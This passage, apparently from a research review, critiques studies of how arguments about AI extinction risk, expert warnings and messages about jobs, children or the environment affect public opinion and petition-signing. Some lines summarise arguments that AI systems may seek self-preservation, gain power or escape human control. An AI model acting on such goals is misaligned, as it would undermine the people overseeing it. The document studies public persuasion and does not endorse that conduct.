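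In the main round, 20% of participants raised their estimate after reading, 15% lowered it and 65% kept it the same. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points, a small change given that estimates averaged 24%, with a median of 11%. If people who changed their estimate were equally likely to raise or lower it, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 7% of the time, so the main round is only weak evidence that a short argument raises people's estimates at all.

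Participants in the main round saw no counterarguments. In the first round, Grace and Young listed some under each argument, and the overall shift was in the opposite direction. Of the 40 people in that round, 21 lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 didn't change it. A split that uneven would happen by chance only about once in 80 tries, so the reversal is hard to dismiss even with so few people. But Grace and Young removed the counterarguments between rounds instead of randomly assigning who saw them, so some other difference between the rounds may have contributed.

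*Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (Grace and Young, 2024) sets out the arguments and the objections to them. The table groups the arguments by how much they raised estimates of the risk, and gives one objection to each.

| Result | Argument | Main claim | An objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Human non-alignment | AI may give some people the power to create a future that most others would find catastrophic | The same applies to anything that empowers people |
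| Best | Catastrophic tools | AI will speed up the invention of other dangerous technologies and give more people access to them | Technologies that could cause extinction may not be feasible soon |
| Best | Loss of control via speed | Events may move too fast for humans to make real choices | AI may also help humans act faster |
| Middle | Second species | Humans dominate other animals through superior abilities, so AI with better ones will dominate humans | Elephants are much cleverer than beetles but have not dominated them |
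| Middle | Competent non-aligned agents | Highly capable AI systems with goals at odds with human welfare will gain power | AI may not tend to have goals that are bad for humans |
| Middle | Loss of control via inferiority | People will leave most decisions to more competent AI systems | People already use far superior software without losing power to it |
| Worst | Powerful black boxes | Developers do not understand how their systems work, so serious accidents are more likely | The harm may still be too small to threaten humanity |
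| Worst | Multi-agent dynamics | AI will intensify competition that leads to results nobody wants | AI's effect on competition is unclear |
| Worst | Large impacts | AI will have very large effects, and large effects bring large risks | Electricity has large effects too |
| Worst | Expert opinion | Well-placed groups often put the chance of catastrophe at, for example, 0.4% to 5% | None of these groups has shown skill at such long-range forecasts |

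The top three arguments are about familiar human processes getting out of hand, and the next three are about AI as a rival. But the samples are too small to support advising campaigners to talk about people misusing AI and leave out machines with their own goals. Each text had only about 45 readers, so a difference between two arguments in the share of readers who raised their estimates would have to be about 17 percentage points to be statistically significant.

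Expert opinion came last, which surprised Grace because people often cite it in public to justify concern about extinction. One reader of her post pointed out a likely reason: the argument gives experts' estimates as a few per cent, while the typical participant had started at 11%, so a typical participant who deferred to the experts would have lowered their estimate. The result is more about that figure than about expert opinion in general.

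The eleventh text was a "control argument". Grace and Young introduced it, like the others, as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but it claimed only that AI might contribute substantially to making music. It was third worst at raising estimates, yet participants rated it third most compelling. Perhaps they found it a good argument that AI will change music. Either way, ratings were again a poor guide to persuasion. For example, one participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 but cut their estimate from 26% to 0%.

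### Text boxes, sliders and buttons

Grace and Young also had some people type their estimates into a text box, some move a slider and others click a button for a range, such as 5–25%. People with sliders changed their estimates much more often, in both directions, probably because it is hard to hit the same spot twice. A slider can therefore make an argument seem to divide readers when many of them didn't mean to change their estimates.

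People gave much lower estimates when they answered with buttons, even before they had read an argument. Young suspects that seeing buttons for "less than 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers feel more acceptable. Buttons also make the average harder to interpret, because AI Impacts converted each range into something like its geometric mean, which is about 2% for the 1–5% button and 11% for the 5–25% button. A change in someone's real view from 4% to 6% would be recorded as a rise of 9 points, while a change from 6% to 24% would be recorded as no change. These errors partly cancel out when averaged over hundreds of people, but an average rise of 1.3 points is small enough to depend on the conversion.

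The way a question is asked can greatly change people's estimates of AI risk. In a public survey that accompanied a forecasting tournament on existential risk, 912 college graduates gave a median estimate of 2% for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The researchers later gave people from the same sample examples such as a 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, then asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower. The examples probably pulled answers down, but a percentage scale may also pull them up, since people rarely see percentages below 1% in daily life.

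AI researchers' views seem steadier, at least when only the wording changes. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its 2023 survey of AI researchers reports that three randomly assigned versions of the extinction question each had a median answer of 5% or 10%. For the public, an estimate means very little by itself, and the change between two estimates in the same format is more informative.

### An evening at Harvard

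A longer argument from a live speaker might persuade people more than a paragraph on a screen. In March 2026 Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Kestin raised objections he had gathered from colleagues and people in AI safety. One was that language models may understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human writing.

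*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared the answers that 89 of the roughly 180 attendees gave before and after the event. Asked how likely AI was to cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power if AI companies carried on largely unimpeded, they gave a median estimate of 50% before and 70% after. The share who agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%.

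Both changes are smaller than they may look. Participants chose among seven ranges, and the median moved from the 40–60% range to the next one up, so 20 points was the smallest rise it could have shown. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 participants stayed in the same range. The three-percentage-point rise in agreement about the global priority is a net gain of two people. Strong agreement rose from 73% to 85%, or eleven more people, and is more informative because it had more room to grow.

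Newcomers moved most. The table leaves out the one person who had heard nothing about the subject.

| Familiarity before the event | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The trend across the table is clear, but the fall among experts comes from two people. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to appreciate the objections. The experts may also have heard Soares's case before, in which case only the objections could have been new to them.

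The audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book that predicts everyone's death. Even before the talk, their median estimate was 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. Some of that gap may come from the added assumption that companies proceed unimpeded, but most of it is probably self-selection. Self-selection could bias the change in either direction, because people who are already worried have less room to become more worried, but people who come to hear an author are also more willing to be persuaded by him. We therefore can't tell from this audience how a random group of Americans would have responded.

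Without a control group, it is also unclear how much of the change came from Soares's argument, since an hour spent thinking about extinction might raise people's estimates whatever the speaker said. Some people may have given the answer they thought was expected, although the survey was anonymous. Dropout may also have added to the rise, since forty people answered only the first round. Organisers of a sold-out event could create a control group by drawing lots for the last hundred seats and also surveying the people who missed out.

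Kestin and Soares measured opinion before the talk and after the questions, so the result combines the effects of the case for worry and the discussion of objections to it. A third survey straight after the 13-minute talk might have shown that estimates rose and then partly fell as Kestin pressed his points, or that Soares's answers to the objections persuaded people more than his talk did.

### Specialists

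If newcomers move most, people who work on AI should be hard to shift. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, emailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of them authors of papers at a leading machine learning conference, and received 111 responses. Participants rated nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated", before and after a short reading. Chance decided which of four readings each person received:

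- an excerpt by Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, on why AI might escape human control
- an essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy on the dangers of new technologies, mostly other than AI
- a vivid account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher
- a *Wired* article about AI that did not mention existential risk, as a baseline

Opinion moved slightly towards concern after the readings, but too little for Field to attribute the shift to them. People responded much the same way to all four readings, including the *Wired* article, though they rated Russell's excerpt the most convincing.

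Field takes this as a sign that experts hold settled worldviews, with one camp seeing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. That may be right, but the test was too small to show it. Only 87 people reached the final part, or about 22 per reading. Answers about overstated risks varied so widely that a simple comparison of two readings would have needed a gap of about 0.7 points on the five-point scale to be statistically significant. Hoes and Gilardi's extinction headlines moved the public by 0.28 at most. Adjusting for people's first answers would lower the threshold, but probably not to 0.28, so Field could easily have missed an effect as large as any that short texts have had on the public.

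Field also argues that many sceptical experts may not know the arguments. About 63% of participants had never heard of "instrumental convergence", or knew only the name. The term refers to a central idea in AI safety, that AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as self-preservation. Participants who knew the term better were somewhat less likely to think the risks overstated (a correlation of −0.23). But the causation could run the other way, since worry may lead people to read about AI safety. The sample also included safety researchers, who know the vocabulary and tend to be worried about the risks. At Harvard, familiarity with the subject was not clearly related to people's estimates before the talk.

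Some of the experts' written comments suggest that a one-sided reading might also fail because specialists can supply the other side themselves, which most members of the public can't do. When Field asked what they found implausible, several criticized extending a trend line into the future. One compared it to assuming from the past growth of computing power that transistors would eventually shrink below the smallest possible length.

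Longer discussion does not seem to change views much either. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) brought together specialists and "superforecasters", generalists with excellent forecasting records, for four months of discussion. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI in the long run. Although participants had incentives to share their best arguments, neither side materially changed the other's views. Karger and colleagues suspect that participants looked for evidence confirming their opinions because events would not soon prove anyone wrong about the distant future.

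Several of the same researchers tried again in 2023 with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical. The typical sceptic worked for about 80 hours over eight weeks, and the typical worried participant for about 31. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding can't explain why they still disagreed. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because of events outside the project, namely growing attention to AI risk from policymakers and the public.

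### Articles for and against AI

With the general public, the length of a message may matter more. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, respondents saw at most one sentence about AI, either that it could solve many of the world's problems or that it might "spell the end of humanity". Support for developing AI was 58% among people who saw neither sentence, 59% with the hopeful one and 55% with the frightening one. Menacing pictures of film robots made no difference.

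In May 2024, researchers funded by Georgia State University tested longer messages on Americans. One group read an invented 426-word news article on AI's benefits for health, work, public safety and education. A second group read a 405-word article on AI's risks in the same areas, such as pupils never learning to write properly. Everyone saw a one-line definition of AI, and the control group read nothing else.

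The article on risks reduced support for developing AI by 0.67 points on a seven-point scale, while the article on benefits increased it by 0.24. On a measure of AI's perceived impact on jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life, the risk article moved opinion by 0.80 points and the benefit article by 0.40. The risk article also raised support for federal regulation by 0.21 points and reduced people's faith in science to solve problems by 0.22. The benefit article had no significant effect on either.

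A shift of 0.67 points is equivalent to two in three readers moving down by one point and the rest not changing, so the article seems to have had a much larger effect than the single sentence. The article was longer and covered many more subjects, and either could explain the difference. Most of it was about present harms rather than extinction, so the result doesn't show that a long argument about existential risk would work equally well.

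The comparison with the control group is also flawed. The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the control group had no article to read. The final sample had 1,330 people in the control group, 829 who read about benefits and 877 who read about risks. Some of that imbalance may have been planned, but if the rule removed the least patient people from only the two article groups, those groups were no longer comparable to the control group. Comparing the two articles with each other is safer because the same rule applied to both. Their readers differed by 0.91 points on support for developing AI, which is still a large gap.

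Nobody in the experiment read both articles, so it offers only indirect evidence about what happens when someone answers a warning by praising AI. If the effects simply added up, someone who read both would end up about 0.4 points more negative about AI's impact than someone who read neither, and support for regulation would stay up because the benefit article did not reduce it. The regulation result may not hold for other messages. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) tested messages about AI's environmental impact on 2,142 Americans and found that positive ones lowered support for regulation.

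### Does a warning survive a reply?

In a formal debate in June 2023, with equal time for each side, the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that AI research poses an existential threat, and the AI scientists Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued that it does not. According to *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, a post on an internet forum, 67% of the audience sided with Bengio and Tegmark at the start. The organiser's page, Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023), records a swing of three percentage points to LeCun and Mitchell, which made them the winners.

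The swing may not reflect any real change in opinion. A commenter on the forum post noted that the voting system failed at the end and people had to vote by email, so the second vote may have missed many of those who took part in the first. The same commenter was more struck by how little opinion had moved, given that 92% of the audience had said beforehand that they might change their minds. Around two-thirds still saw a threat after hearing two well-known scientists deny it, but they had also heard two others affirm it. A yes-or-no vote also can't register a change in confidence, such as from 60% sure to 90%.

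Majorities also supported caution in policy surveys that presented a common objection to it. The Program for Public Consultation (2025) gives respondents background information and arguments for and against each proposal before asking for their view. In one such survey, reported by CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, 74% of Americans favoured working towards a treaty to ban lethal autonomous weapons after reading both that such weapons could get out of control and that enemies who ignored the ban might gain the upper hand. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reports that a majority of American voters preferred stricter AI rules even when the question mentioned that China might take the lead. Since no group heard only one side, the surveys can't show how much the objection reduced support.

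Grace and Young's counterarguments may have had such a marked effect partly because of who made them. People expect a debater's rivals to disagree, but Grace and Young listed the objections directly under their own argument without answering them, and readers may have taken this as an admission that the argument was weak. A reader of the post called the reversal "embarrassing" for humanity and proposed following each counterargument with a response. The reversal isn't necessarily irrational, though, because someone who vaguely assumes that there must be a strong case for AI risk, and then sees a short argument with two plausible objections, has a reason to lower their estimate.

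The fall also doesn't prove that the arguments had no effect. Suppose support for a safety law is 50% among people who read nothing, 46% among those who read only a reply to a warning, and 49% among those who read both the warning and the reply. Together, the two texts lowered support by one point, but the warning raised it by three points among people who read the reply. Grace and Young had no group that read only counterarguments, and such a group's estimates might have fallen even further.

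A one-sided test can also lead campaigners to choose the wrong message. A vivid warning might gain 5 points alone but only 1 against a good reply, while a duller one gains 3 alone and 2 against the reply. The usual survey experiment would favour the vivid warning, but the duller one would work better for a campaigner facing organised opponents. Some researchers have shown people both sides. Brewer, Cuddy and colleagues (2024), in *Artists or art thieves?*, included tweets with competing views of AI image generators, and Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) used balanced political speeches to study why AI has not become a more divisive issue. A comparable test for warnings of extinction would need all four groups from the example above.

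Such a test would need about 8,700 people in each of its four groups, or 35,000 in total, to detect with 80% power that a reply cancels a warning's 3-point effect. That is four times as many as a simple test of the same warning against a control group. A campaigner who is sure that opponents will reply only needs to compare people who read the reply alone with people who read both the warning and the reply, so a smaller sample is enough.

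## Which harms make people act, and which only worry them?

Worried people often do nothing, but campaigners who want new laws need supporters who will sign petitions, write to politicians or join a group. Two studies tested which harms are most likely to prompt such action. Trippenbach and colleagues, working for the Seismic Foundation and its partners, tested messages on Americans. Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, ran a preregistered trial in Britain. Extinction came last in both. Job loss came first in the American study, but in Britain it scored only a little over half as much as environmental damage.

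The British figures below come from *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay on an internet forum, not from the Lab's report. A technology entrepreneur wrote the essay and uses the figures to argue that campaigners should stop leading with extinction.

| | Trippenbach and colleagues | Social Change Lab |
|---|---|---|
| Country and date | United States, October 2025 | Britain, March 2026 |
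| People | 1,063 | 3,467 |
| Task | Pick the most and least compelling of four short messages, 15 times | Read about harms from AI, then say how willing they are to act |
| Top harm | Jobs | Environmental harms |
| Bottom harm | Existential risk | Extinction |
| Real action counted | None | Signatures on a petition for AI regulation |

### The American ranking

Trippenbach and his co-authors wanted to know which worries campaigners could turn into action. They started from a survey of about 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland, which Seismic ran in June 2025. People ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. When asked about AI directly, 60% were concerned about its effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs.

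The researchers wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each respondent judged 15 random sets of four messages. The paper presents the results as showing which messages would make people most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative. But the researchers didn't offer anyone a petition to sign, so the choices are at best people's predictions of what would make them act.

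Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, perhaps because of international tensions at the time. Respondents were more likely to pick the messages on inequality, mental health and existential risk as the worst in a set, and existential risk scored lowest.

Chance explains little of how the individual messages ranked. Respondents judged 15,945 sets, so each message appeared about 3,500 times. If people had chosen at random, each message would have won 25% of the sets it appeared in. Even if we count each person's repeated judgments of a message as one, the margin of error on a message's win rate is under 3 percentage points.

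The ranking of themes is less certain, because three messages are a small sample of what a campaigner could say about each one. In one mental health message, for example, a speaker called AI a good therapist until it made them doubt what was real. Respondents disliked it so much that it lowered the whole theme's score. The other two messages averaged zero, meaning that people picked them as best about as often as worst. Without the therapist message, mental health would have ranked above both inequality and existential risk.

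The three messages about children, by contrast, all scored about the same, so that theme's high rank probably doesn't depend on the wording of one message. The researchers also varied the tactics, but the theme mattered more. For jobs and children, stating the risk worked better than appealing to what other people think or telling a vivid story. The researchers acknowledge that they tested only a few of the many possible messages. Better-written messages about extinction might have scored higher, though probably not higher than those about jobs.

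### Who preferred what

Preferences varied by age, sex and politics:

- People aged 65 and over with adult children responded most strongly to messages about children and jobs.
- Women responded more than men to messages about children, which were also the second choice of people without children.
- People aged 25 to 34 responded most strongly to inequality, and those aged 35 to 44 paid more attention to mental health.
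- Messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, but it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. The claim in the paper's abstract that it was the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics" is therefore too strong. The result for 18 to 24 year olds may be due to chance. If the sample matched the adult population, only about 130 respondents were under 25, too few to reliably rank themes with similar scores.

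Seismic also looked for receptive audiences in its five-country survey. It asked people to place themselves between opposing statements on 15 subjects and sorted them into 20 groups by their answers. It then picked out five that were unusually likely to take civic action and were either unusually concerned about AI or unusually exposed to it at work. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend two of these. "Tech-Positive Urbanites" are educated, use AI a lot, fear for their own jobs and protest more than most people. "World Guardians" are richer, somewhat older and socially progressive, and often sign petitions.

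The researchers call these groups the easiest to mobilise, which is a reasonable guess but an untested one. They chose the groups partly because their members already take part in politics, and did not test whether any message made them do more. The jobs message, which did best overall, may also be wrong for one of the groups, the World Guardians. They don't see their own jobs as especially vulnerable, and worry more about future generations and about AI making decisions in war, so they might respond better to a message about weapons.

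### Is extinction an ineffective theme?

The paper concludes that existential risk "is not an effective theme for engaging the public". MaxDiff scores can't show this because they only compare messages with each other. Extinction messages could raise people's willingness to act and still come last. Hoes and Gilardi, who used a control group, found that extinction headlines made people take the danger slightly more seriously. The MaxDiff result supports the narrower conclusion that a campaigner with room for one message to the average American should probably make it about jobs or children.

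Trippenbach and colleagues' second argument is that three years of prominent extinction warnings have not produced a mass movement. They attribute this to people's avoidance of thoughts of death, poor grasp of exponential growth and lack of personal experience of such a danger, but they did not test these explanations. But other warnings have not produced a mass movement either. In an earlier funding proposal on the crowdfunding site Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, Social Change Lab observed that there were no mass demonstrations demanding accountability for AI. Fear of losing work to AI was already common at the time, and it had not led to such demonstrations.

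Polls don't settle whether extinction warnings work. According to the paper, which cites Seismic's survey among others, concern about losing control of AI has held steady at around 60%. The forum essay says Seismic found a fall from 67% to 36% in two years. The figures probably come from differently worded questions. Even a real fall wouldn't show that the warnings had failed, since concern might have fallen further without them.

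A movement also doesn't need to appeal to the average person. In a footnote, Trippenbach and his co-authors say that they and others in AI safety were moved to act by early warnings of mortal danger, and suggest that such people are unusual. But a few thousand of them could be enough to start a campaign, and they wouldn't show up in an average score. The researchers could look for them in their existing data by counting the respondents who consistently chose the extinction messages over all others. If that group is 2% of the public, extinction messages may be a good way to recruit activists even though they do poorly with everyone else.

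### What does a score of 14 mean?

Social Change Lab's trial is potentially better evidence about action, because the researchers randomly assigned people to readings and then measured their willingness to act. Environmental harms scored 100 on its index, job loss 58, relationship harms 38 and extinction 14. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* treats the extinction score as strong evidence that extinction doesn't move people, but doesn't explain how the index works.

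The index, on which environmental harms scored 100, must be relative. If 100 were the highest possible willingness to act, everyone who read about environmental harms would have had to give the maximum answer, which is not credible. The Lab more likely gave the top-scoring harm 100 and scaled the rest to it. Zero can't simply be the lowest-scoring harm, because extinction came last and scored 14. Zero may be the level in a control group, or the index may average several measures, each running from 0 for the weakest harm to 100 for the strongest. In the second case, environmental harms would have come first on every measure, and extinction last on most but not all.

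Either way, 14 out of 100 could mean a large or a tiny disadvantage. Suppose the index used only petition signatures, with the control group at 0. The table shows two invented sets of results that would produce the same scores.

| Reading | Index score | Signed, if harms differ a lot | Signed, if harms barely differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (control group) | 0 | 22.0% | 26.0% |
| Extinction | 14 | 23.4% | 26.3% |
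| Relationship harms | 38 | 25.8% | 26.8% |
| Job loss | 58 | 27.8% | 27.2% |
| Environmental harms | 100 | 32.0% | 28.0% |

A campaigner who switched from extinction to the environment would gain almost nine signatures per hundred readers in the first case and fewer than two in the second. Both cases fit the only figure the essay gives for the petition, which is that over a quarter of participants signed it.

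The second case would also be indistinguishable from chance. The Lab's proposal described eight groups. If the final trial also had eight, all of equal size, each had about 430 people, and the margin of error on the difference in signatures between two groups would be about 6 percentage points. A ten-point lead for environmental harms would then be clear, but a two-point lead could easily be due to chance. The ranking may well be sound, since a scale of willingness can detect smaller differences than a yes-or-no petition, but the index alone doesn't show that it is.

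### Was there a control group?

Neither the essay nor the proposal mentions a control group that read nothing. If there wasn't one, the trial can't show whether reading about extinction made anyone more willing to act.

The petition doesn't show whether people sign more readily after reading about one harm than another, because the essay gives a single figure for the whole trial. Signing is a real action, and a quarter of participants is an impressive number. But many of them might have signed even if they had read nothing, since the essay reports that 89% of Britons want an independent AI regulator with real powers. The figure shows only that people in a survey will sign a petition for AI regulation when someone offers them one.

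The Lab also found that anger was the only emotion that predicted whether concerned people would act. People were readier to act on harms happening now and on harms to others, especially those they felt responsible for. If the Lab only measured anger, instead of provoking it in a randomly chosen group, the result doesn't prove that an angrier message would work better. Someone who already resents technology companies is likely both to feel angry about whatever the reading describes and to sign the petition.

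### Why job loss seems to do worse in Britain

The two studies disagree less about jobs than they seem to. Both put job loss above extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues had no environmental theme in their American test, so job loss couldn't rank below one. In Britain, job loss scored 58, but its rank can't be inferred from that score alone. It may have come second, in which case adding environmental messages to the American test could have produced much the same order.

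Britons do worry about AI's effect on jobs, so the British result doesn't reflect a lack of worry. The polling company Opinium surveyed the British public, young people, students and employers in April 2026 for King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026). Most people thought AI would destroy more jobs than it creates (Desmarais, 2026, *Mass unemployment, civil unrest*), and more than two-thirds of workers were worried about the economic impact (Horton, 2026, *Fear outweighs optimism as Britons brace for AI-driven job disruption*).

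The best explanation comes from Seismic's focus groups. Participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely linked the threat to their own work to political action. They often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. Someone with that attitude could choose the jobs message every time it appeared in a MaxDiff test and still see no reason to write to a politician, which a question about willingness to act would reveal. The finding is more believable because it weakens the researchers' own advice to lead with jobs, so they had no reason to exaggerate it.

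The studies differed in other ways that could matter. Trippenbach and his co-authors thought inflation and the cost of living had probably boosted the jobs messages in the United States. American respondents compared single sentences, while British ones spent time reading. The news also changed between the two studies. In the week a scandal over sexualised images made with the chatbot Grok peaked, the Lab noticed a surge of anger about child safety in participants' written answers. Researchers would have to use both methods in both countries at the same time to separate these explanations.

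Relationships show a similar gap between worry and action. In the five-country survey, slightly more people were concerned about relationships than about jobs, yet relationship harms scored well below job loss on the British index. The essay suggests that they would have scored higher if the reading had been about children, and cites the 69% of parents in Seismic's survey who worried about their child having a romantic relationship with an AI. This is plausible, because messages about children did well in the United States. But the 69% figure measures worry rather than action, and the Lab did not test a message about children's relationships with AI.

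An independent experiment by Brodeur and his co-authors gives some support to the environmental result. Negative messages about AI and the environment raised Americans' support for regulation and lowered their support for subsidising AI-enabled technology. Messages about the environment can therefore change opinions outside Britain too, although the experiment did not compare them with messages about jobs or extinction.

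### Data centres and marches

The forum essay argues that events outside surveys show the same pattern. More than 800 community groups in 49 American states are organising against data centres, and that number more than doubled in the first three months of 2026. A petition in a small Pennsylvania town collected over 1,800 signatures and stopped a project. By contrast, about 300 people came to the campaign group PauseAI's biggest protest against extinction risk, held in London in February 2026.

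The march is a poor test of extinction messages. *One year of PauseAI UK* also puts the turnout at around 300, but says that half the marchers came with Pull the Plug, a group that campaigns on AI's existing harms. A disappointing turnout would therefore count against messages about present harms too. A participant writing in Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026) recalled "thousands of other people", but the lower figure is more credible because PauseAI, as an organiser, had reason to report a bigger crowd.

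Signing a local petition is also far easier than travelling to a march. People who oppose a data centre have a specific project to stop, a council that will decide on it and, often, a personal stake. The essay concedes that they are protesting about water, electricity bills, noise and spoiled landscapes, not about AI in the abstract. People who fear extinction have no comparable local decision to contest. Having a nearby target may move people to act more than the type of harm does. If so, extinction campaigners would gain more from finding a local fight they can win than from campaigning about a different harm.

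Local campaigns can succeed without changing national policy. A town that defeats a data centre may only send it to another town. In Waging Nonviolence (2025), Social Change Lab argued that resistance to AI remained scattered and local and dealt with specific harms instead of the larger risks, whereas the climate movement had combined such concerns into a global demand.

### Changing minds and collecting signatures

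Few studies of AI messages count real actions. Besides the Lab, Battiston and colleagues recorded signatures on Change.org petitions in the United States, Germany and Italy. The most detailed comparison of opinions and actions comes from research on other subjects. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, had 14,779 British adults talk to AI models for about seven minutes on average. The models tried to persuade most of them to support a real petition on a subject such as nuclear disarmament, child poverty or the treatment of pigs. The control group chatted about a neutral topic such as recycling.

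To sign the petition, people had to go to a separate web page, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive emails from the organisation behind it. The researchers counted only those who completed every step. The conversations raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and by 19.7 in the second.

They also made people more favourable to the petitions, but the conversations that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Across the 15 combinations of AI model and conversation type in the first experiment, the correlation between effects on opinion and effects on signing was 0.05. Across the eight persuasion strategies in the second, it was 0.18. Neither correlation was statistically significant.

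These correlations are imprecise because they rest on so few points. The true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.5 to +0.5 in the comparison with 15 points, and from roughly −0.6 to +0.8 in the one with eight. The data therefore rule out a near-perfect match between opinion and action, but not a fairly strong one.

What happened when the models concentrated on facts is better evidence. In the first experiment, a prompt to give people information about the issue had almost three times the effect of other prompts on support for the petition (0.20 standard deviations against 0.07), but about the same effect on signing. In the second, it was again among the best strategies for changing opinions, and the worst of the eight for signatures:

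| Strategy | Extra signatures (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All strategies combined, at the model's discretion | +23.7 |
| Planning when and how to act | +21.2 |
| A series of growing commitments | +20.6 |
| Facts about the issue | +16.2 |

Another strategy tried to arouse empathy and moral outrage. It increased signatures but was not among the top three, which is a reason to doubt that anger is especially good at making people act. Even the factual strategy produced far more signatures than no persuasion at all, so the choice of technique mattered much less than whether the conversation took place.

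The explanation may be that messages change some people's minds and prompt different people to act. In exploratory analyses, Hackenburg and colleagues found that opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who had. An argument can persuade sceptics without making them care enough to sign. Supporters already agree, so their opinions can't change much, but they may need only a request and an easy way to respond.

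If AI risk works the same way, campaigners may be putting too much effort into choosing the most alarming harm. Large majorities already favour regulation, and for them, a direct request and an easy next step may matter more than whether the message is about jobs or extinction. The chatbot study can't confirm this, because none of its petitions was about AI risk in general (the closest opposed facial recognition) and it compared ways of promoting the same cause, whereas Seismic and the Lab compared different harms. Its participants were also paid to have a conversation that most people would never start. Still, the result resembles that of the climate experiment, in which the interventions that strengthened belief were not the ones that increased action.

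### The case for telling legislators about extinction

Extinction's low rank with the public is weak evidence about how politicians respond. The campaign group ControlAI briefs legislators on the risk of catastrophe from AI. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, ControlAI's team of three persuaded over a hundred parliamentarians from different parties to support AI safety measures publicly. The essay calls this work critical, although it argues that campaigners should drop extinction as a message for the public.

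There are good reasons the same message might do better in a politician's office. A briefing allows time for an argument that doesn't fit into one sentence, and the politician can ask questions. Legislators also don't need to feel personally threatened to take the subject seriously, because planning for unlikely disasters is part of a government's job. Three people can meet several hundred politicians, though they couldn't talk with millions of voters. Persuading one in three of those politicians would be a great success, even if the message ranked last in a national survey.

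ControlAI's record doesn't show that warning about extinction was the reason for its success. To judge that, we would need to know how many legislators it approached, and how many would have backed the same measures after a briefing on children or jobs. Persistence and personal contact may explain most of its success. Declaring public support also demands less of legislators than voting against their party.

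The group could test its own message by randomly choosing half its briefings to open with extinction and the rest to open with present harms, then asking every legislator to support the same statement. With 100 legislators in each half and support near 50%, the margin of error on the difference would be about 14 points. The test could therefore detect only a large difference, but it would still be better evidence than a list of supporters.

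Campaigners disagree about whether legislators will act without pressure from voters. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that when the public pays little attention to an issue, elites and institutions decide the outcome, and that in the United States this currently favours the technology industry. On this view, briefings can win legislators' sympathy but won't get laws passed. The opposite argument is that low public attention frees legislators to follow their own judgement, because few voters will punish them for it. Both may be true at different stages, since a politician can sign a statement when the public is paying little attention but may need public support once companies lobby against a bill.

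That is why Trippenbach and his co-authors, who are themselves worried about catastrophe, want to mobilise people around jobs and children. They hope that anger over a chatbot's role in a suicide, for example, could lead to safety testing before release, independent audits and legal liability, all of which might also reduce larger risks. They cite a British precedent, in which the father of Molly Russell, a teenager who had died, campaigned against harmful content on Instagram. The Online Safety Act that followed covered far more than his complaint, and the government later extended it to AI chatbots. But this is a single success picked in hindsight, and they admit that such campaigns could instead stop at age limits or parental controls.

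Warning people about job loss looks like an especially uncertain way to build support for AI safety laws. People who fear for their jobs may want something else, such as retraining, which would not make AI systems safer. The King's College London survey found strong support for government-backed retraining as well as for tighter regulation. Similarly, people who oppose a data centre may stop campaigning once the developer withdraws. Before choosing a harm to mobilise people, a campaigner would need to have people read about different harms, offer them all the same petition for safety testing, and count how many sign after reading about each harm.

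## Do warnings from experts and company leaders persuade, or do real incidents work better?

There is little good evidence on whether warnings from scientists, warnings from AI company leaders, or accounts of real incidents persuade people best. In focus groups in the summer of 2026, an account of a real incident seemed to persuade conservatives where company leaders' warnings had failed. In the best experiment on sources, which was about AI and the environment, citing a scientist rather than a journalist made almost no difference to people's beliefs.

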